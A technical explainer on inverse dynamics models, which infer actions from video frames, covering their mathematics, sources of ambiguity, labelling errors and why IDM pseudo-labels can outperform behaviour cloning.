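# The reliability of inverse dynamics models for labelling and attributing actions

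## What is an inverse dynamics model, and what are its labels used for?

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers the action taken at a moment from observations before and after it. Suppose that in one frame of a screen recording of someone writing a letter, the last line ends in "Than", and in the next it ends in "Thank". Any viewer would conclude that the writer pressed the K key between the two frames, even though the recording doesn't show the keyboard. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, by the company Standard Intelligence, describes an agent that operates a computer by keyboard and mouse. The work relies on a neural network that makes the same kind of inference over millions of hours of video.

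People have put enormous amounts of video online of themselves playing games, editing films and writing code, but almost none of it comes with a record of what they pressed. Agents learn most directly from examples that pair each picture with an action, and an IDM can supply the missing actions by inferring them from the video. An overseer could also use an IDM to infer what an agent did from a recording of its work when there is no log of its inputs. Both uses depend on the inferred actions being correct.

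### Three models of one recording

The state, $s_t$, is the full condition of the world at time step $t$. For a computer, it includes the clipboard and the files on disk as well as the picture on the screen. The observation, $o_t$, is the part of the state that reaches the recorder, which here is one video frame. The action, $a_t$, is what the agent does at that step, which may be a keypress, a mouse movement, a motor command, or no input (the null action). A trajectory is the whole sequence $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T$, and a video found online is a trajectory with the actions missing.

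*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) connects these terms with two rules: the next state depends on the present state and the action, and the observation depends on the state. An action therefore shows up in video only if it changes the state in a visible way. For example, pressing Cmd+C changes the clipboard but may not change any pixels.

Three models can be trained on the same trajectories. They differ in what goes in and what comes out.

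| Model | Form | What it predicts | In the letter-writing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | $p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$ | The next action, from the frames so far | After "Than": perhaps K, perhaps a space |
| Forward model | $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$ | The next frame, from the current frame and an action | "Than" plus the K key gives "Thank" |
| Inverse dynamics model | $p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$ | The action at one step, from the frames on both sides of it | "Than" followed by "Thank": the K key |

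(The names are not settled. Standard Intelligence uses "forward dynamics model" for the part of its system that predicts the next action, which makes it a policy in the sense of the table.)

The subscripts in the last row matter most. A policy runs while events unfold, so it can use only past and present frames. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) call such a model causal in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. An IDM works on a finished recording, so it can be non-causal, meaning that it may also use later frames. One later frame is enough for the letter K, but copying needs many more. Standard Intelligence points out that nobody can label a Cmd+C until the pasted text appears, which may be minutes later. Existing models differ a good deal in how much time their input covers. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an openly released labeller for screen recordings, takes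 ten screenshots at five per second as input. That window covers about two seconds, so it can't include both a copy and a paste made ten seconds later.

The three models are also tied together mathematically. Zhu writes the joint probability of an action and the next observation in two ways: as policy times forward model, or as a prediction of the next frame times inverse model. Setting the two equal and dividing gives, with $h_t$ for everything observed and done so far,

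$$p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}{p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy of whoever made the recording. An ideal IDM therefore combines two kinds of knowledge: how the environment responds to each action, and how often this sort of person takes it. Usually the first dominates. Only one letter key turns "Than" into "Thank". But a full-sized keyboard has two Enter keys, and in most programs both start the same new line. Suppose the people in the training data use the main one 95 times in 100. The forward term is then identical for both keys and cancels, and the model assigns 0.95 to the main key whatever the frames contain. Apply it to a bookkeeper who works on the numeric keypad and it will be wrong most of the time, although the software behaves exactly as before.

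### How the labels come about

Training an IDM requires some trajectories with their actions intact. The usual way to get them is to pay people to play or work as normal while a program logs their input. Each logged keypress or motor command is a ground-truth label. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

which is large whenever the model gives a low probability to the action that the log contains.

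Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Its loss is the same sum with the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$, in place of the IDM. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two are combined. The IDM learns from a small dataset with actions, then infers an action for every step of a much larger dataset without them. A policy then learns from the result by behaviour cloning. The inferred actions are called pseudo-labels. The cloning loss treats them as if they had been recorded, so it gives a wrong pseudo-label the same weight as a correct one.

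### An older meaning, and where the learned models came from

Engineers had been using the phrase "inverse dynamics" long before anyone applied it to video. In robotics it names a calculation. *A ROS2-based software library for inverse dynamics computation* (2025) gives the standard equation,

$$\tau = g(q) + r(\dot q) + b(q, \dot q) + M(q)\,\ddot q$$

in which $q$, $\dot q$ and $\ddot q$ are the positions, velocities and accelerations of the joints. The terms on the right account, in order, for gravity, for friction, for Coriolis and centrifugal effects and for inertia, and $\tau$ is the set of torques that the motion requires. Specify the motion and the robot's physical parameters, and the torques follow. Biomechanics uses the same idea to estimate the loads on a person's joints from the movement of the limbs.

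A learned IDM also infers causes from effects, but it uses video frames and statistics where an engineer uses exact joint motions and equations of motion. When an arm holds still against gravity, every term except $g(q)$ is zero, and the equation still gives the torque that keeps the arm up. On video, however, an arm held up by its motors can look identical to one resting on a hidden support.

The idea of a learned inverse model came from the study of movement. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) recounts proposals from the 1980s and 1990s that the cerebellum, a brain region that helps coordinate movement, learns both forward and inverse models. The forward model receives a motor command and predicts the resulting movement. The inverse model receives a desired movement and computes a command that would produce it. The inverse model was harder to explain,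 because learning it seems to require examples of the ideal command, which the brain doesn't have. Kawato proposed feedback-error learning, which trains the inverse model on the corrective commands that a feedback loop issues when a movement goes wrong. In machine learning, *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) used learned internal models for a related problem, training a system when the teacher can specify the desired outcomes but the dynamics linking actions to outcomes are unknown.

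A more direct method is to issue random commands, record what happens, and fit a model from outcomes back to commands. When several commands have the same outcome, however, a network that outputs one number tends towards their average, which may not produce that outcome. For example, if a robot can steer left or right around a post, the average command steers it into the post. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a real robot poke objects on a table at random more than 100,000 times and store an image from before and after each poke. To avoid the averaging problem, they divided the possible pokes into bins (a 20 by 20 grid of locations, 36 angles, and 11 lengths, including one for no poke) so that the network could assign probability to several different pokes at once. To move an object, they then gave the network a picture of the goal in place of the "after"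 image.

Other researchers have used inverse models for purposes other than control. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Pathak and others in 2017 trained an encoder to predict actions so that it would discard exogenous change, which is change in the scene that the agent's action did not cause, such as drifting clouds.

Researchers soon began using inverse models to label other people's behaviour. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) had an agent learn an inverse model from its own random actions and then use it to infer the missing actions in demonstrations. In 2022, Baker and colleagues labelled Minecraft videos at internet scale, using a model trained on contractors' logged play. Labelling uses nearly the same mathematics as motor control but poses a different problem. In motor control, the model proposes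 a command that would bring about a desired later state, whereas in video labelling the later state has already happened, and a label is correct only if it identifies the action that caused it.

### Labelling found video

The largest use of IDM labels so far is to create training data. An hour of Minecraft at twenty steps a second contains 72,000 actions, too many to annotate by hand. According to Standard Intelligence, the largest open dataset for computer use has under 20 hours of full-rate video. The company trained its IDM on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video. Morin and colleagues list applications of the same method to driving and robots. The video can also be synthetic. *VeriTouch* (2026) describes how a system called DreamGen generates videos of a robot handling objects, infers the actions in them, and adds the results to the robot's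 training set. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) starts with video of human hands, generates matching video of a robot, and uses an IDM to infer the robot's joint commands.

In a corpus of this size, one wrong label has almost no effect, and if errors are random, the correct labels outweigh them. Systematic errors are more harmful because they recur in the same direction in the same situations, so more data does not average them out. An IDM that regularly misses Cmd+C would produce millions of examples in which people appear to paste without having copied, and a policy trained on them would learn to do the same. The damage appears only later, in the policy's behaviour, where it is hard to trace back to the labels. When Standard Intelligence found that its agent's typing improved more slowly on inferred labels than on contractors' logs,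 it believed that noise from the IDM was responsible but could not establish this.

### Turning a predicted video into commands

An IDM can also be part of the agent. A video model predicts what should happen next, and the IDM supplies the action that leads from the present frame to the predicted one. Microsoft's *PIDM*, a project on agents that learn video games from a few demonstrations, describes these two steps as choosing a desirable future and then acting to get there. The problem is the same as in motor control, with a generated frame as the desired state. Morin and colleagues prove that, given unlimited unlabelled video and large enough models, this arrangement yields the same policy as labelling the video and cloning the behaviour in it. The difference is that the agent executes the inferred action immediately instead of using it as a training label.

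When a system acts on a label, a wrong label produces a wrong movement. The harm depends on what the movement does and how soon the system can correct it. Agrawal's robot took a new picture after every poke and used it to compute the next one, for up to ten pokes, so a poor poke usually only led to a detour. But if the robot had knocked a glass to the floor and broken it, further pokes could not have undone the damage.

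Real footage of an agent always has a true sequence of actions behind it, but a generated clip may show a movement that, as Zhu notes, is infeasible. An IDM will return a command for it anyway. Some developers therefore work on the video model instead. According to *VeriTouch*, a system named EVA decodes actions from generated clips and rewards the generator when those actions are smooth and within the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. This makes the commands safer to execute, but does not guarantee that they accomplish what the clip shows.

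### Reconstructing what an agent did

Sometimes the list of actions is useful in its own right. p(doom)'s model turns a screen recording into a table of keypresses, clicks, scrolls and cursor movements, each tied to the last frame before its effect appears. Someone investigating an AI agent's session would want such a table if they had the video but no trustworthy input log. IDMs can also help check other models. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) uses an IDM to infer actions from game video that a model has generated.

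Individual labels matter far more in an investigation. In training, a label is one example among millions, and a robot can look again, but an investigator may need a single label to establish whether the agent deleted a file or the file disappeared for some other reason. A wrong label can cause misattribution, which means crediting an agent with an action it did not take or missing one that it did. If a labeller is right 99 times in 100, a table of 10,000 actions will contain about 100 false entries, and nothing will distinguish them from the correct ones. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because the formula above gives little weight to actions that were rare in the training data, and the actions that prompt an investigation tend to be rare.

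p(doom) warns that its model may miss or invent actions that leave no visual evidence. Even visible evidence can be fragile. In the inverse-rewards study, the researchers took a game frame of a tree trunk and retouched nothing but the cracks in the wood, and the IDM returned the wrong action.

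## When can an action be recovered from what was observed?

An action is recoverable when no other action could have produced what the recording shows. When someone types "Thank", the k on screen shows that they pressed the K key, but the capital T doesn't show which Shift key they held. When several actions could have produced the same change, even a perfect IDM can't determine which one occurred, and its best prediction depends on the habits of the people who supplied the training data.

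### What a perfect IDM would answer

If the recording captures the full state, $s$ before the action and $s'$ after it, the earlier formula for an ideal IDM becomes

$$h^*(a \mid s, s') = \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b p(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Each product is the probability that the person takes an action and that it leads to $s'$. The sum covers every available action $b$, so the ideal IDM, $h^*$, gives $a$ its share of all the routes to $s'$. This is Bayes' rule, with the policy $\pi$ as the prior. Comparing two actions makes its structure easier to see, because the denominator cancels:

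$$\frac{h^*(a \mid s, s')}{h^*(b \mid s, s')} = \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{p(s' \mid s, b)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

The first factor measures how much better $a$ explains the change than $b$ does. The second measures how much more often people choose $a$ than $b$. If $b$ could never lead to $s'$, the answer is certain, however often people choose each action. If both actions lead to $s'$ equally often, the first factor is 1 and the answer depends only on how often people choose each one. Hutter and Hansen (2022), in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, discuss the extreme case, where the agent's actions have no effect on the environment and the ideal inverse model is therefore just the policy.

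Researchers have disagreed about how much the policy's habits matter. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) trains an inverse model on a simulated agent's 100,000 most recent steps, which come from many successive versions of its policy. The paper argues that the model is valid for all of them because it reflects the simulator's physics, which do not depend on the policy. Sun, Vemula and colleagues had argued the opposite in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019). They call an inverse model "ill-defined" without a policy, and warn that a model trained on another policy's actions has no general guarantee of labelling an expert's correctly. Each paper is right in some cases, because the formula shows that physics is enough only when a single action could have produced the transition. Sun and colleagues make an exception for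 deterministic environments where each action leads to a different next state. The formula extends this exception to random outcomes, as long as no two actions can lead to the same next state.

Whether different actions have the same outcome can depend on who is acting. Morin and colleagues trained IDMs on mazes in which the expert never walked into a wall. Every step moved it by one square in the direction it had chosen, so a very simple model (a linear classifier) could label the steps perfectly. A clumsier agent in the same maze would sometimes have walked into a wall and stayed where it was, leaving no movement to show which direction it had tried.

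### A player facing a wall

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. A player in a first-person game stands against a wall, and the next frame is identical to the present one. Either the player was idle (the null action) or the player pressed forward and went nowhere. Both actions lead to the same frame with certainty. In the labelled recordings, players were idle in 90% of such frames and pressed forward in the other 10%. So

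$$h^*(\text{forward} \mid s, s') = \frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

and the most probable label is "idle" every time. On new recordings of the same players, that label is wrong in 10% of these frames.

Suppose the IDM is then used on an AI agent that is bad at recognising walls and presses forward in 60% of such frames. The frames look the same as before, so the IDM returns "idle" again, and 60% of its labels for these frames are wrong. It still assigns each label a probability of 0.9. Validation did not reveal this problem because the validation recordings came from the same players as the training data.

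Drawing labels at random from the IDM's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, barely helps. The error on the original players rises to 18%, and the error on the new agent falls only to 58%. Random draws do label 10% of the frames "forward", the correct share for the original players, whereas the most probable label is never "forward". *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves more generally that the ideal IDM's probabilities, averaged over the futures that a population produces, reproduce that population's policy exactly. The overall share of each action can therefore be right even when labels for individual frames are wrong, but it is only sure to be right for the population that supplied the training data.

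There is some evidence that IDMs in practice rely partly on what players usually do. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Keys*, trained IDMs to recover five keys in the racing game Trackmania from about 25 minutes of play. They compared their best IDM with policies trained by behaviour cloning, which predict the keys without seeing any later frames. They used the F1 score, which counts both missed and invented presses and is 1 for perfect labels. The cloned policies typically scored about 0.9 on the accelerator and 0.8 on steering, and the IDM scored 0.92 and 0.87, so access to later frames helped only a little. The researchers suspect that their IDM had partly learned the players' average policy, but say this needs further checking. With so little training data, the IDM may also not have learned to infer the keys from the frames well.

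### Where the ambiguity comes from

The wall example is one case of an action with no visible effect, and Pillai and colleagues describe others. A Trackmania car that steers while pressed against a wall may not turn, and the only trace of the keypress is a slight change in the angle of its wheels. Braking in mid-air has no immediate visual effect, and their model failed to detect it. Such presses may still use up a limited resource or add an item to an inventory, and their consequences may appear long after the frames given to the model.

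In other cases the effect is clear, but several inputs can produce it. The two Enter keys on a keyboard are a harmless example, since an agent learning to write letters can use either. The ambiguity is more serious in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that movements with the same endpoint can involve different contact forces or pass through unsafe positions on the way. A gripper may hold a glass gently or almost hard enough to crack it, and the two images can be identical. An IDM can narrow the possibilities to actions that fit the image, but its choice among them can only reflect patterns in its training data.

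Copying and pasting is the standard example of a delayed effect. Someone highlights a sentence, presses Cmd+C, switches to another document and presses Cmd+V forty seconds later. An IDM given only the frame after the copy has to rely on how often people copy what they have highlighted. If it is also given the later frames, it can infer the copy from the paste, because the sentence that appears in the second document must have come from the clipboard. In the formula, the probability of the rest of the recording replaces the probability of the next frame, and a recording that contains the paste is very unlikely if nobody copied the sentence.

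A later paste shows that a copy took place, but not exactly when. If the text stayed highlighted for three seconds in a video at 30 frames a second, the copy could have happened at any of 90 frames. A copy that the person never pasted, or replaced with another copy, may leave no trace. Standard Intelligence designed its labeller to use later evidence where it exists. The model receives all the frames together, with blanks in place of the actions. It fills in the labels with the highest confidence first, then uses them to predict the rest, so an obvious Cmd+V can help it place the earlier Cmd+C. More context helps only if it includes the action's effect. When Pillai and colleagues lengthened their clips from 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, their results did not improve.

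A recording can also miss an effect that was visible at the time. A hand may hide the object it is moving, or a dialog box may cover the text that is changing. A low frame rate loses whatever happens between frames. p(doom)'s labeller, which takes five screenshots a second, cannot detect that a user scrolled down and back up between two of them.

Hutter and Hansen prove that an IDM that is perfect for single steps may not contain enough information to label actions across a gap between frames, even together with the policy. One of their examples works like a menu on a screen. When the menu is closed, a click opens it and waiting leaves it closed, and the user does each half the time. Whatever the user does, an open menu closes at the next step half the time in program A and always in program B.

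An IDM that sees every frame can use the same rules for both programs. If a closed menu opens, the user clicked. If it stays closed, the user waited. If the menu was already open, both actions are equally likely. If every second frame is dropped, the recording can show the menu closed in two consecutive frames. Either the user waited twice, or the user clicked and the menu opened and closed again, with the open menu in the missing frame. In program A, each sequence has a probability of 1/4, so the chance that the user clicked first is 1/2. In program B, waiting twice still has a probability of 1/4, but the sequence that starts with a click has a probability of 1/2, so the chance of a click rises to 2/3. To label the gap correctly, the IDM has to account for how each program behaves between recorded frames.

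Random transitions can also hide the action. Morin and colleagues tried a version of their maze in which the agent sometimes stayed put regardless of its action. When the agent moved, its direction still revealed the action, but when it stayed put, the ideal IDM could do no better than repeat the expert's policy. If the agent never moved, the IDM performed identically to behaviour cloning and lost its usual advantage of needing fewer labelled examples.

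The remaining source of ambiguity is exogenous change. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) describes each transition as a chain in which the agent's action $a_t$ and uncontrolled sources $\xi_t$, such as camera motion or moving bystanders, together change the physical state, and the camera turns that into a change in the picture. An IDM has to infer $a_t$ from the picture without access to $\xi_t$. In one failure reported by Pillai and colleagues, a car stuck at a barrier was reversing to the right while the game's camera was also moving, and the IDM labelled the action as forward and left. The researchers had given the model optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames, but they point out that it measures displacement and not its cause.

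Much exogenous change does not make actions harder to recover. Suppose clouds drift across the sky independently of the player's actions, and the player ignores them. The clouds then contribute equally to every term of the formula and cancel, as Hutter and Hansen show for any state that divides in this way. Exogenous change causes problems when it looks like the effect of an action, or when the player reacts to it. If players usually jump when an enemy appears, the sight of an enemy makes "jump" a more probable label before anyone has jumped. Models that learn latent actions are more prone to these problems because they have no recorded actions to show which changes the agent caused.

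### Why two valid answers can average to an invalid one

An IDM that outputs a single number, such as a mouse movement or a motor command, tends to average the valid answers because it is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a game's camera turns to face the opposite way between two frames, and the player is equally likely to have turned it 180 degrees left or 180 degrees right. A model that always answers "right" is correct half the time and off by 360 degrees the other half, so its average squared error is 64,800. A model that always answers zero is off by 180 degrees every time, so its average squared error is only 32,400. Training therefore favours zero, which means that the player did not turn the camera, even though the frames show that it turned.

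Whenever the correct outputs vary for a given input, a model trained on squared error likewise converges to their mean, as *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (2026) explains. Bishop and Svensén (2012), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. The model had to work out the joint angles from the position of the hand. Many positions have two solutions, with the elbow bent one way or the other. A neural network trained by least squares tended to return their average, which is a straight arm. For example, when the elbow should be at a right angle in either direction, the hand belongs about 0.82 units from the shoulder, but a straight arm puts it at 1.0.

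The remedy is to output a distribution over actions. Bishop and Svensén's own model assigned probabilities to several candidate solutions and then took the most probable one, which made its errors much smaller. *Mimicking Better* uses a mixture density network, which has the form

$$p(a \mid s, s') = \sum_k \alpha_k(s, s')\,\psi_k(a \mid s, s')$$

Each $\psi_k$ is a distribution around one candidate action, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of that candidate. For the camera, the network could place one component at 180 degrees left and another at 180 degrees right, each with a weight of one half, leaving almost no probability at zero. The bins Agrawal and colleagues used for their poking robot can also represent several separate candidate actions.

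Predicting a distribution over actions helps more with control than with labelling. A robot can pick either bend of the elbow and succeed, because both bring the hand to its target. But the player turned the camera in only one direction, so a labeller that picks one from the distribution avoids an impossible label and is still wrong half the time.

Labels that are each reasonable alone may not fit together in a long sequence of actions. Suppose the K in "Thank" is equally likely to belong to either of two neighbouring frames. A model that draws each frame's label independently will put a K in both frames a quarter of the time, producing "Thankk", and in neither frame another quarter of the time, producing "Than". This may be why Standard Intelligence found that typos were extremely common when it trained its non-causal IDM with an ordinary classification loss. Its later method takes into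 account the labels already filled in, so it can avoid a second K once it has placed the first.

### A task that defeated every method

An early experiment suggests that unobserved factors can limit an inverse model regardless of how its training data is collected. *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning* (Hong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared five ways of collecting this data for a simulated robot arm. Two used random actions and expert demonstrations, respectively. Another two used agents that explored, one through curiosity about outcomes it predicted badly and the other through random noise in its parameters. The fifth, the paper's own method, rewarded an agent for taking actions that the inverse model failed to identify. Each model then had to infer the actions needed to reproduce the sequence of states from a successful expert run.

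When the arm only had to reach a point, all five methods had a 100% success rate. In the FetchSlide task, where the gripper sends an object sliding across a slippery surface, all five failed, even the model trained on an expert's demonstrations of that task. The researchers suggest that the models failed because they could observe the positions and velocities of the gripper and the object but not the friction, which also affected the object's movement.

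The result is limited evidence about labelling because the test measured whether the arm completed the task. A small error in a push can send an object past its target even if the inferred action is nearly right. The models were also trained on squared error, so averaging may have contributed to the result.

### Which errors more data removes

*ATM* (2026), a paper on planning with learned world models, gives a standard way to split an inverse model's error in two. Write $x$ for everything the IDM sees and $h(x)$ for its answer. Then

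$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - h(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a - \mathbb{E}[a \mid x]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] - h(x)\|^2$$

The last term is the distance between the model and the best possible model, and more data or better training can shrink it towards zero. The term before it is the variation in actions that remains when $x$ is known. It does not contain $h$, so no improvement to the model can reduce it. For keypresses and other discrete actions, the equivalent minimum is the probability that the ideal IDM's top prediction is wrong, which is 10% for the original players at the wall.

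Applying the IDM to an agent other than the one it was trained on adds a third kind of error, because its labels reflect the training agent's habits. The table compares possible remedies using the numbers from the wall example. In every row, the IDM gives the most probable label.

| What the IDM learns from | Wrong labels, original players | Wrong labels, new agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original players' recordings | 10% | 60% |
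| A hundred times as many recordings of the same players | 10% | 60% |
| Recordings of the new agent, with its actions | 90% | 40% |
| The original players' recordings, in a game where half of all forward presses shake the picture | 5% | 30% |
| The original players' recordings, with the keys shown on screen | 0% | 0% |

Training on more recordings of the same players changes nothing, because the IDM has already learned their habits. Learning the new agent's habits removes 20 of the 60 percentage points, but makes the labels for the original players much worse, since the IDM now predicts "forward" every time. Removing the other 40 points requires recordings that contain more information. Even a faint and unreliable sign of the keypress, like the shaking picture, improves the new agent's labels more than learning its habits does.

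Real systems have the same possible remedies. Higher resolution might reveal the angle of a car's wheels, and a longer clip might include the paste that follows a copy. Pillai and colleagues also recommend larger and more varied datasets, to keep IDMs from defaulting to an average policy, but they add that "scale alone cannot remove visual ambiguity". In the wall example, a wider range of players might reduce the share of idle frames from 90% to closer to 50%. The IDM would be less confident in its wrong labels, but the frames would still not show whether the player had pressed the key.

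## Why train a labeller instead of a policy on the same data?

Anyone with ten hours of logged play could train a policy on it directly by behaviour cloning. The alternative is to train an IDM on those hours, use it to label a thousand hours of other video, and clone the behaviour in all of it. This adds labelling errors, so it makes sense only if a model learns to recognise actions from ten hours of play much better than it learns to choose them. Baker and colleagues found that an IDM needed less labelled Minecraft play than a policy did, even though an IDM takes in two states where a policy takes in one, and models with more inputs usually need more data. Morin and colleagues argue that this should be common because the true inverse model is often simpler and less random than the policy of the expert who made the recordings.

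### Recognising a step is often simpler than choosing it

In Morin and colleagues' mazes, where the expert never walks into a wall, the state $s$ can be just the agent's position $(x, y)$, and the change in position identifies the action. The difference $s' - s$ is $(1, 0)$ for a step right, $(-1, 0)$ for left, and $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ for up and down. The whole inverse model fits in a small matrix with one row per action:

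$$\text{scores} = W(s' - s), \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

For a step right, the four scores are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the highest one gives the label. The same rule works in every square of every maze.

The expert's policy has no such rule. The right direction in each square depends on where the walls and the exit are, so a model more or less has to memorise the route, and labelled steps from one corridor are little help in the next. In mazes of up to 50 by 50 squares, a linear policy never matched the perfect accuracy of a linear IDM. A five-layer network could learn the policy, but with few labels it did worse than the linear IDM, and the gap widened as the mazes grew.

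The IDM still outperformed the policy when the researchers used the same five-layer network for both, which suggests that the linear IDM's advantage was not only due to small models needing less data. They attribute the result to a known tendency of neural networks. When many solutions fit the training data, training usually finds a simple one, which helps most when the function being learned is simple.

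Goals also make the policy's task harder. When the exit moved between runs, a cloned policy could not reach perfect accuracy unless its input included the exit's location. The IDM could identify which way the agent had stepped without that information. This matters for found video because the people in it pursue goals that nobody recorded.

*Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) warned that an inverse model may be harder to learn than the policy, and recommended starting with behaviour cloning whenever the policy is easier. For example, suppose a driver holds the accelerator at the same point along an empty motorway. The policy is a constant, but a model inferring the pedal's position from video would have to account for the slope, the wind and the weight of the car.

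### Recognising a step is less uncertain

The comparison of randomness does come with a guarantee. The conditional entropy $H(a \mid s)$ measures how uncertain the action is, on average, to someone who knows only the current state. Learning the next state as well cannot increase that uncertainty:

$$H(a \mid s, s') \le H(a \mid s)$$

Morin and colleagues illustrate this with an open 20 by 20 grid, where an agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Every route that goes only right and down is equally short. If the expert chooses between right and down by coin toss at each square, the action is uncertain by one bit everywhere except along the far edges, where only one direction remains. Knowing the agent's next position removes the uncertainty. The two sides of the inequality can also be equal, for instance when the expert always takes the same action in a given state, or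 when the action does not affect the next state.

Randomness makes learning slower for the same reason that measuring a coin's bias takes many tosses. The researchers recorded 26 runs of 38 steps each and kept the action labels for only a fraction of the steps. They counted how often each learned policy reached the corner in 38 steps, the minimum, so a single wasted move meant failure. With few labels, the cloned policy did worse as the expert became more random, while the policy trained on IDM labels changed much less. Part of the difference may come from coverage. A more random expert wanders over more of the grid, and the cloned policy learned only from the labelled steps, while the policy trained on IDM labels learned from all 988.

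### From better labels to a better policy

With unlimited unlabelled video, an IDM leads to the same policy whether it labels the video or turns a video model's predictions into actions. Morin and colleagues' proof of this is short. Let $\hat h$ be the learned IDM and $v^*(s' \mid s)$ the true probability that the expert goes from $s$ to $s'$, which a video model would learn from unlimited video. An agent that draws a next state from $v^*$ and then an action from $\hat h$ follows the policy

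$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \int \hat h(a \mid s, s')\, v^*(s' \mid s)\, ds'$$

Now suppose the IDM labels the video instead. A share $v^*(s' \mid s)$ of the recorded steps that start in $s$ lead to $s'$, and the IDM labels those steps with action $a$ at the rate $\hat h(a \mid s, s')$. Summing over $s'$ gives the same integral, and behaviour cloning converges to these proportions if the policy model is large enough and training finds the best fit.

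The proof assumes that labels are drawn at random from the IDM's probabilities. If the IDM always gave its most probable label instead, a policy trained on those labels would never press forward at the wall in the previous section, although the original players sometimes did.

A perfect IDM reproduces the expert's policy exactly, and an imperfect one's error limits the policy's error. Write $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution $q$ is from the true one, $p$. With $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $h^*$ for the true inverse model,

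$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h^* \,\|\, \hat h)$$

The averages are over the states and transitions that the expert produces. To prove the inequality, Morin and colleagues consider the action and the next state as a pair. The true probability of a pair is $h^* v^*$ and the learned one is $\hat h v^*$. Both share the factor $v^*$, so the divergence between them equals the labeller's error. The policy concerns only the action, and ignoring the next state cannot increase the divergence.

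The bound assumes that the labelled and unlabelled recordings come from the same expert in the same environment, which is seldom true of found video. It also doesn't prove that labelling beats cloning, which requires the labeller's error to be smaller than the cloned policy's. Simplicity and low randomness make this likely but don't guarantee it.

The inequality also does not work in reverse, so a policy that behaves just like the expert does not prove that its labels were correct. Suppose an expert at a junction turns left and right equally often, and an IDM always gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong direction. Its divergence from the truth is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, which is large. But the mislabelled left and right turns balance, so a policy trained on these labels still turns each way half the time and its error is zero.

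### Sixteen games and two robot tasks

Morin and colleagues tested the explanation on Procgen, a set of 16 simple arcade-style games, using 2.6 million steps recorded without actions and a varying number recorded with them. In 9 games, labelling outperformed behaviour cloning by "a few orders of magnitude", presumably in the number of labelled steps needed. In the other 7, the gain was modest or absent.

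They then sorted the games by what can move the player's character. In some games, including Maze, Miner and Starpilot, it moves only in response to an input. In seven others, it can also be moved by momentum (Caveflyer and Chaser), gravity (Climber, Coinrun, Jumper and Ninja) or moving platforms (Leaper). The average advantage of labelling was smaller in these seven. A character that jumps keeps rising after the keypress and then falls without one, so its displacement no longer identifies the action. The IDM also received only two frames, with no earlier frame to show directly how fast the character was already moving.

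Randomness also had the predicted effect, though less clearly. The researchers estimated it from the predictions of trained models, and the policy was more random than the IDM in all 16 games. Labelling tended to help more in games where this difference was larger, but the correlation was imperfect. Because there were so few games, and the researchers grouped them using their own judgement, the results support both causes but don't show how much each contributes.

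The robot tasks were Push-T, where a round tip pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and LIBERO-10, ten longer manipulation tasks. About 5% of the demonstrations had actions (10 for Push-T and 2 for each LIBERO task). Every model first learned to predict video from all the demonstrations, so behaviour cloning also got some benefit from the unlabelled data. The IDM-based policies still outperformed it in most settings. Their lead was especially large on Push-T, where the action is the tip's location, which an IDM can infer directly from the image. Labelling did slightly worse than pairing the IDM with a video model. The equivalence proof assumes unlimited video, so it does not rule out this difference.

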